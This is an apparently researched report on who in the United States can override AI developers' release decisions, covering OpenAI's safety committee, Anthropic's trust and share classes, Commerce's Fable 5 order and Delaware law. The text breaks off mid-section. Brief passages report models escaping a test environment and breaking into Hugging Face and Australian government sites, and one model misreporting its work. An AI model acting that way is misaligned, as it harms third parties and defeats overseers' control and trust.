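# Who can override an AI developer's deployment decisions in the United States: boards, states or the federal government

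## What it means to override a deployment decision

An AI model is a trained computer system that produces text, code or actions in response to requests. The developer, the company that trains the model, decides whether outsiders may use it, which outsiders, and on what conditions. As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States settles who else may overrule that decision. The authority is spread among directors and trustees inside the company, stockholders and attorneys general who can go to court, state regulators, and federal departments. Their powers come from different bodies of law, and someone who holds one of them often lacks the rest. This report covers United States federal and state law, but not the rules of the European Union and other foreign governments, which also bind American developers that do business there.

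### The decision and the people who ordinarily make it

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release, restrict, delay, withdraw or internally use a model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against misuse. It restricted Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone.

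Restricted access can have several levels. The Mythos partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic (2026) launched in April with Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others. In October the company moved the programme's members into one tier of a three-tier scheme, in which security teams apply for the access level that suits their work.

Internal use is easier to overlook because customers don't see it. A company can use a model it never releases to write code and run experiments. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to meet its legal duties, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable may be approved for continued development and internal use as well as for deployment. Internal use can also cause harm outside the company, and a law that covered only public releases would not address it. In September 2026, OpenAI apologised because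 its models had entered four Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation (The Korea Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Executives ordinarily make deployment decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory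 Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

These documents identify who normally makes the decision but are less helpful about how disagreements are resolved. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, grants that Anthropic's safeguards are substantive but still advises investors to ask how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, board and trust, and whether the arrangement would survive the cost of a delay.

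An override occurs when someone other than the ordinary decision-maker changes a deployment decision against the decision-maker's will. A company that holds back its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, has therefore not overridden anyone. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users accurately what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

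The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an override. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for all users. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed with the order but was complying.

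Some cases fall in between. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that, in response to a government request, the company would first offer its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to selected partners whom the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland describe pressure in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, and the order against Anthropic very likely influenced OpenAI's answer. But a developer's compliance with a request does not show that the official had the legal power to enforce it.

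### Five powers that people confuse

The most obvious way to override a release is to use a stop power, which is legal authority to forbid or halt a release before harm has occurred. Some who appear to hold this power can only ask someone else to use it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and in September 2026 asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party while the case is pending. His demands included a bar on developing new models without additional safeguards, which only the judge can order.

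A regulator might delay a release or attach conditions to it without forbidding it, for example by requiring a month of testing, a licence or a list of approved customers. In practice, a condition can have the same effect as a ban. On its face, Commerce's order only required Anthropic to get permission before it gave foreign nationals access to Fable 5. But Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so the order stopped access for everyone. Restoring access also involved conditions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method of getting around its safeguards in more than 99% of cases. When Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models.

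The power to compel allows its holder to make a developer supply a model it would rather withhold, or supply it on terms it has refused. The power to stop a release does not by itself give someone this power, just as a building inspector who can close a restaurant cannot order the owner to cook.

Courts and agencies may punish a developer after it has released a model unlawfully or done harm with it, through fines, damages or, under some statutes, criminal sentences. The threat of punishment can influence a developer beforehand, and officials often attach it to another power. The Miami Herald reported that Commerce's letter to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Still, a developer facing only a penalty can choose to accept it, whether the penalty is for acting or for refusing to act. When the Defense Department moved in March 2026 to designate Anthropic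 a supply-chain risk, after the two sides failed to renegotiate a contract, it penalized the company for its position but did not thereby obtain the model on the department's terms.

Finally, someone may have the right to replace the people who make deployment decisions. Stockholders ordinarily elect a corporation's directors, who appoint the chief executive. Anthropic's trust has this kind of power over a majority of the company's board. The power is broad, because new directors can change almost any policy, but it is slow and indirect.

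Different bodies can hold these powers, as an invented company, Alder AI, shows. Alder has five directors, three of them elected by a trust that has no other rights. On Monday the chief executive announces that a new model will be released on Thursday, and the trustees think it unsafe. They cannot forbid the release, demand more testing or fine anyone afterwards. They can elect new directors, but the bylaws require ten days' notice, so the public will have had the model for a week before the new majority can meet and order its withdrawal. Alder's state attorney general can seek penalties in court if the model harms residents, but has no vote on who sits on the board. A federal department that wants the model for its own work may have neither power, and can only offer a contract that Alder is free to refuse.

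### The layers of law

A company's own rules apply most directly to its deployment decisions. A corporation's charter is the founding document it files with a state, and its bylaws govern matters like meetings and elections. Either may give a committee or a trust a say over releases. Contracts add promises to customers, investors and cloud providers, but a court that finds a broken promise usually awards money and seldom orders the company to perform. A safety framework, which sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks, is generally less binding than a charter. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and its board can approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amending a charter normally requires a vote of the stockholders as well as the directors.

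These documents operate under the corporate law of the state of incorporation, usually Delaware, wherever the company has its offices. That law governs the relations among the corporation, its directors and its stockholders. A Delaware judge can decide whether a charter provision is valid, or whether directors broke their duties of care and loyalty when they approved a release. Corporate law was not designed for judging how dangerous a model may be.

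State regulatory law and tort law address danger, and they apply to companies that operate in a state even if they are incorporated elsewhere. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a regulatory law, places duties on developers of the most capable models before any harm occurs. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets injured people sue for compensation. A state attorney general may also sue, as Florida's has done, and may ask the court for an order as well as money.

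At the federal level, Congress passes statutes, and agencies act under the powers those statutes give them. The President directs the agencies through executive orders, but needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution to bind a private company. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no choice, so it had to rely on a statute, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Just Security noted at the time. Under that law the department may privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, and it has fairly regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and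 chip-making equipment bound for China.

It is doubtful that the statute covers a chatbot. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet applied its order to foreign nationals of every country. More fundamentally, the export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the source code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce had earlier classified cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

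The department's best reply is probably that a rival can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of the other model's answers. The essay counters that the regulations exclude compiled programs from this kind of export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from a compiled program to its source code. That seems a strong answer, at least for users inside the country. A company sued on these grounds on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. By then, an order of uncertain legality had kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

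Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and valid federal statutes are the supreme law of the land. They prevail over conflicting state law, and state judges must apply them. An agency's rule also prevails, but only if a statute gave the agency authority to make it. This displacement of state law is called preemption. It takes several forms, and how far it goes depends largely on what Congress enacted.

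Although federal law is supreme, a federal rule that permits a release does not require it. When Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic became free to offer Fable 5 to foreign nationals again, and it chose to do so the next day. If its executives had kept the model offline, by their own decision or on the board's instructions, they would have broken no federal rule, because a private refusal to release a model does not conflict with a rule that merely allows the release. The government would need a separate power to compel the release.

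### Disclosure rules, process rules and stop powers

Laws about AI releases also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the developer. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report information but leaves the release decision to the developer. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy such a rule in the California act. The framework defines the severe risks OpenAI looks for, including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable, and California officials can read its reasoning but have no say in its conclusion.

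A process rule requires steps, such as testing, an audit or notice to an agency, without fixing the outcome. The vetting in the June 2 executive order would become a process rule if Congress made it compulsory. A developer would then have to hand over its model and wait out the vetting period, but could release the model afterwards even if the government's testers disliked what they had found. Companies also write process rules for themselves. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review limited to whether it followed its own procedures.

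A stop power lets someone outside the ordinary chain of decision look at the same test results and refuse the release. The quickest way to classify a bill or a company policy is to ask what happens if the tests go badly. If the developer need only report the bad result, it is a disclosure rule. If the developer must complete further steps and may then release the model, it is a process rule, which can delay the release by weeks but cannot prevent it. Penalties alone do not change the classification. A fine for lying in a safety report, for example, does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model that it has described truthfully. But if the law forbids the release of a model that fails the test, the testing requirement is a stop power, held by whoever grades the test.

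Anthropic's objection on June 12 depended on this distinction. The company wanted Congress to pass a statute letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It had instead received a letter that gave no details of the danger.

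## Board committees and trusts that can stop a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given people outside management some authority over releases. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a particular model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors, but it votes on the case for a release only in one narrow situation. The other large American developers leave the decision to their executives and, ultimately, to whoever controls the stockholders' votes.

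### OpenAI's chain of decision

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the public benefit corporation (PBC) that trains and sells OpenAI's models. A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation in return for commitments. OpenAI made these commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same ones.

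Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's staff test a new model before release for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, then judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can ask for information and review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

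On that description, the committee gets involved at the end and has to act on its own initiative. The memorandum with California seems to put it in a stronger position. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit and the PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The difference matters most when the committee hasn't acted, for example because it is still reading the test results. A release that needs the committee's approval has to wait, whereas it can go ahead if the committee only has a power to intervene.

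It isn't clear which of these OpenAI has. "Effective" might only mean that the committee can block what it dislikes in practice, and the memorandum describes the right as consistent with practice before the reorganisation. OpenAI hasn't published the contract. It also hasn't explained what counts as a matter of safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. These lawyers regard the reorganisation as a major loss for the public. A chatbot that encourages lonely teenagers to depend on it, for example, could be a safety issue or an ordinary product question, and the committee's authority may depend on which it is.

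The committee's power to halt a release is clearer. It can require mitigation measures, including a halt, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a new model falls below the risk threshold for biological weapons, and the chief executive approves its release. The committee can still stop the release if it distrusts the tests or thinks the threshold is too high.

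On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's PBC and the committee's members may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The PBC's charter forbids them to weigh stockholders' financial interests, so a director can't justify a release by pointing to the revenue that a delay would cost. Anthropic is also a PBC, but its directors have to balance those interests against the public benefit, and Anthropic has announced no exception for safety. The OpenAI rule may be easy to satisfy in practice. A director who believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals can vote for an early release on mission grounds, and an outsider would struggle to prove that money was the real reason.

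If the committee blocks a release, the chief executive and the PBC's board have no right to overrule it while the contract is in force. The nonprofit's board probably can, because it defined the committee's authority in a written consent of September 2024, and a board can ordinarily change what it has delegated. OpenAI promised California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority and a prompt copy of any material amendment to the contract. The advance notice gives the attorney general time to object, but no veto. Most of the people who could weaken the committee also run the business it supervises, since nearly all of the nonprofit's directors sit on the PBC's board.

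The nonprofit has a second, slower way to stop a release. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. New directors could then give the chief executive different instructions or replace the chief executive.

### How the committee has used its authority

The best evidence that the committee does more than receive reports comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for the answers also delayed the model. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

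Kolter's account is some evidence that the committee can act, since he gave it under oath and the critics accept it as such. But it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether OpenAI's staff already had doubts. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has only asked for delays that management could easily accept. Nobody outside the company has yet seen the committee refuse a release that the chief executive badly wanted.

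In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures before the break-in, or whether the committee took part in the decisions to keep testing.

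The committee's authority covers model development as well as deployment, and it can require measures up to and including a halt. It could therefore probably have ordered OpenAI to stop or change the tests, provided it knew about the problem. A power only to halt releases would have been of little use here, because the models were still in testing. Kolter has the right to attend meetings of the PBC's board and to receive whatever safety information that board receives. If staff decide that a warning is too minor for the board, the memorandum doesn't require them to send it to Kolter, although the committee can always ask for information.

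The incident also exposed a gap in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's last update, in April 2025, left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, to be worked out before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company made a preliminary finding that its upcoming model Astra might have critical capabilities in cyber operations. It paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising protections it should have had in writing. That objection seems fair, but the committee can still require a halt whether or not the framework has a threshold for the case.

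### Part-time members, shared directors and missing staff

The critics' main complaint is that the committee lacks capacity. All of its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Directors who want to challenge a safety report need someone to read the underlying tests, and without independent staff they have to rely on the employees whose work they are reviewing.

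Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (PBC). Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that does the research and "ensures safety", and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. His description leaves out the nonprofit's role in supervising safety. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on the nonprofit for that supervision. The nonprofit could supervise safety without repeating all of the PBC's research, which it makes sense to keep in one place.

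OpenAI's nonprofit does not have to hire its own experts. The memorandum obliges the PBC to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The nonprofit's directors could therefore fix any shortage of staff on the committee, although employees borrowed from the PBC would still have their careers at the company they were checking on.

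The overlap between the boards makes these problems more serious. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board, so every other member of the SSC had duties to both organisations. OpenAI had promised to have at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year of the reorganisation, by late October 2026. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Both run companies that OpenAI presents as customers on its website. The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalties is annual training in directors' duties to each board, which offers limited protection.

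OpenAI also had to publish a report, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission. By September it had not published the first one or named the second nonprofit-only director, and it is unclear whether it has done either since. OpenAI could easily use the report to answer several of the questions above, for instance by saying how many people work for the committee and when the committee has delayed a model.

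### The precedent of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board once used a much stronger power than halting a release, but its decision was reversed. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, investors had no vote, and the directors owed their duties to the mission.

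Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the removal, signed it too. Altman was back by November 22, and three of those four directors left the board. Nobody had gone to court or found a flaw in the board's authority, but the employees could have continued their work elsewhere, leaving the directors with little to control.

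The OpenAI dispute does not prove that boards are unable to stop a determined AI company. It was about trust in the chief executive, and OpenAI said after an outside law firm's review that the removal had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees have much less reason to resist a committee that delays one model for six weeks, because they keep their leader, their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and some of them may agree with the delay. This is a good reason to give a safety body a specific power over releases, rather than only the power to dismiss people. Employees would have more reason to resist an indefinite delay when rivals are about to release models of the same strength, because their shares would again be at risk.

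The episode also showed how much a board depends on what management tells it. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. A board can't stop a release it doesn't know is coming. The committee's final review of new models and Kolter's right to attend the PBC's board meetings are both improvements on that situation.

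### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic also tests each model internally before release. According to Sharma's summary of the company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), employees on its Frontier Red Team analyse how the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee this work. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Sharma does not mention that this committee can halt a release on its own, the power that makes OpenAI's committee unusual.

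Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and decides how the policy is interpreted. The officer and the chief executive share final authority over risk assessments, and the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

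These assessments appear in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models then publicly available and some that the company uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. When the executives tell the board and the trust their decision, they also pass on employees' criticisms of the draft.

The board and the trust get a vote under the exception for "marginal risk". Suppose Anthropic concludes that a model would help a small team make a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards leave a serious risk. If the company argues that the model's benefits to medicine outweigh this risk, the chief executive and the officer can approve the report themselves. If it argues instead that three rivals already sell models that help such a team just as much, so holding this one back would protect hardly anyone, the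 board and the trust must both approve the report. That argument may well be correct in a particular case. But it makes sense to require a second opinion, because every developer can make the same argument about the others, and all of them can then release models that none would defend on their own merits.

This is the trust's only direct vote on the case for a release, and it has weaknesses. Someone has to decide that the marginal argument plays a major role, and the policy doesn't assign that decision to anyone outside management. A report that makes both arguments could also be written to rely mainly on the other. Sharma raises a related worry, advising investors to ask who ensures that the company has the required approvals before it proceeds.

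The vote is also tied to a Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't publish with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't expressly require the board or the trust to approve that analysis, even if it is mainly about marginal risk. Finally, the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the trust's vote without the trust's agreement. The trust could respond by replacing directors.

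Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. This could give trustees without technical training a way to test management's case. But requesting a review does not suspend a release, and Anthropic has so far said only that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

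Anthropic's employees may be a better source of warnings. At least 200 of them see each final Risk Report without redactions. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the people who can receive it include at least one board member. At OpenAI, much of what the SSC's chair hears depends on how much the PBC's board hears.

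The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic explains that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be less safe as a result. It still promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead over everyone else, or when all its close competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match.

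Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a co-author of the Not For Private Gain report, has criticised Anthropic for abandoning the unconditional promise. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos. The list is good evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes hold a model back, but it doesn't show what happens when management would rather not. Under the old policy, a director who wanted a pause could point to a written rule requiring one. Now the director has to persuade colleagues that a pause is wise, except in the two situations in which Anthropic still promises a delay.

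### Anthropic's share classes and the seventh director

Anthropic's board can order the chief executive to withhold a model whatever the policy provides, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of the corporation. Who chooses the board therefore matters more than what the policy provides. Anthropic settled this in its IPO filing of October 2026 with five classes of stock. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the classes as follows.

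| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other vote | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
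| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share always carries 50.1%, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the share, so Amodei doesn't control it alone. If the co-founders can't form a majority, the share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. These rules, and the terms for ending the arrangement, come from Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, and when it ends Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not elect, to a board with staggered terms.

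According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the IPO. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and had left the fourth empty. So in early October 2026 the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only half of its six serving directors, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

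The seventh seat is the hardest for the trust to fill. Sharma reports that the charter Anthropic proposed for the IPO adds approval requirements to one of the seats that the trust elects. The trust can choose three of the seven directors alone, and the founders' votes decide three others. If the trust and those who must approve its choice can't agree on the seventh, the trust and the founders have three directors each and neither has a majority. The trust can probably block a candidate it dislikes, but it can't be sure of getting one who will support it against the founders.

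### What the trust can do about a release

Anthropic's trustees can elect directors, but they can't veto a release. A veto would decide that one question and leave everything else unchanged. To stop a release, the trustees would have to remove directors who disagreed with them, find replacements, and hope the new board agreed with them. They couldn't instruct the new directors, who would owe their duties to the corporation and have to weigh stockholders' financial interests along with the public benefit. A new director might study the test results and side with management. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit notes in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, because only the board has that power.

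The trust's influence may still be larger than its formal powers. Directors have a reason to listen to trustees who can end their appointments. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and the trustees also advise management on major decisions. But a threat to replace directors is only believable for something very serious. Trustees who thought a model needed three more weeks of testing would be unlikely to replace the board to get them, whereas OpenAI's SSC could ask for the extra testing.

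The trust is not known to have forced a decision on management. It is unclear what part, if any, it played in the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's executives had the authority to restrict the model and presented the restriction as the company's own choice, so it was not an override, even if the trustees encouraged it. Anthropic did not add regular briefings for the trust to its scaling policy until the end of that month. The trust comments publicly on the company's conduct at the end of the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, and Anthropic (2026) plans to issue such a report every year.

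Some of the doubts about OpenAI's committee also apply to Anthropic's trustees. The trust should have five members, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but in October 2026 it had four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. All are eminent and have other occupations, and none is known for work on AI safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Anthropic would presumably reply that it picks trustees for a range of expertise, and that they hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management.

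That independence weakened in August 2026, when the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). No one has pointed to a rule that the move broke, but trustees who might want a senior job at the company have a reason to avoid quarrels with its executives. OpenAI directors who run companies that are OpenAI customers have a similar problem, and a longer gap between the two roles would help in both cases.

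Other people can also undo the trust's decisions, or the trust itself. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe. There is a reasonable case for one, since trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise keep control of a very powerful company even if they used it badly. thezvi concludes from the IPO filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can now overrule the trust. If so, the trust is best placed to restrain management when the staff are divided. If the founders and employees agreed with one another, the trust would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, except that its opponents could use their votes instead of threatening to leave. Public investors have little say either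 way, and few of them could meet the conditions for enforcing the trust's terms in court.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no outside trust or nonprofit above it. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework have internal councils of senior staff review and approve a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. The council members work for the company, and its executives can change what the councils do. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

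Meta made what looks like a firmer promise in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It said it would not release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a "critical" risk model. Meta's own leaders decide which category a model belongs in, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of the stockholders' votes.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set numerical limits that a model should meet before deployment in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. One was to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a judgment about acceptable risk, but this one is not demanding, and the company can change it. The framework put named employees in charge of particular risks but gave no outside body the power to refuse a release. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and Elon Musk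 controls SpaceX.

The boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have the same general authority over management as Anthropic's board, so they could order their companies to withhold a model. But at Meta and SpaceX, directors who did this against the wishes of Zuckerberg or Musk would be defying the person whose votes keep them on the board.

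## Who can challenge a board's decision in court

If a chief executive released a model over a safety committee's objection, someone would have to sue to enforce the committee's veto, and a judge would have to decide whether that veto was valid. For OpenAI's PBC and Anthropic, the answer depends mostly on Delaware's corporation statute. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so different rules apply to it.

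### When a veto binds the board

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware statute, the board manages a corporation's business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. A veto written into the charter is therefore fairly safe, but one that exists only in a policy is weak because the board that adopted the policy can change it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's vote on marginal-risk reports, for example, comes only from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If the board let a release go ahead without that vote, the trustees could object, but they would probably have no claim that the board had broken the charter.

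Contracts that limit a board's power are a harder case, as a long dispute over the investment bank Moelis & Company showed. Before the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that required the board to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action, including adopting a budget and replacing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that much of the agreement was invalid on its face because it interfered with the board's management of the company, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026).

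The court did not object to founders' vetoes in themselves. The bank could have put most of them in its charter, which is a public document. The court also allowed for ordinary commercial contracts. A lender may forbid a borrower to take on more debt, and by the same reasoning a cloud provider could probably make a developer promise to run certain tests before a release. Moelis's agreement failed because its whole purpose was to settle who governed the company.

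Delaware's legislature responded within months with Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. It lets a corporation promise current or prospective stockholders not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of named persons or bodies. The corporation must get something in return, though its board decides how much is enough. Such a contract can't do anything a charter could not lawfully do, and directors still owe their usual duties when they sign it and carry it out.

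In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. The judges did not decide whether the agreement was valid, and they also avoided the new section (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). Delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one, which can never become valid. An act is void only if the company had no lawful means of achieving the same thing (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, 2026). Moelis & Company had one, so its agreement was at most voidable. The fund's claim dated from 2014, and the court applied a three-year limit by analogy with an ordinary statute of limitations (HSF Kramer, 2026).

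A developer can therefore give an outsider a contractual veto over releases, as long as it signs the contract with a stockholder. Suppose a university's safety institute wants the right to block any model that fails its tests. If the institute owns no shares, section 122(18) doesn't cover its contract, and a stockholder could challenge the veto with the arguments that won in 2024, which the Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected. The institute could probably fix this by buying one share. Or the developer could sign the contract with an existing investor and agree in it to get the institute's consent before releasing a model.

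### The contract behind OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI needs a contract of this kind because its safety committee, the SSC, belongs to the nonprofit. A Delaware board can delegate power to a committee of its own directors, but the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the PBC, so the PBC's board couldn't simply make the SSC one of its own committees.

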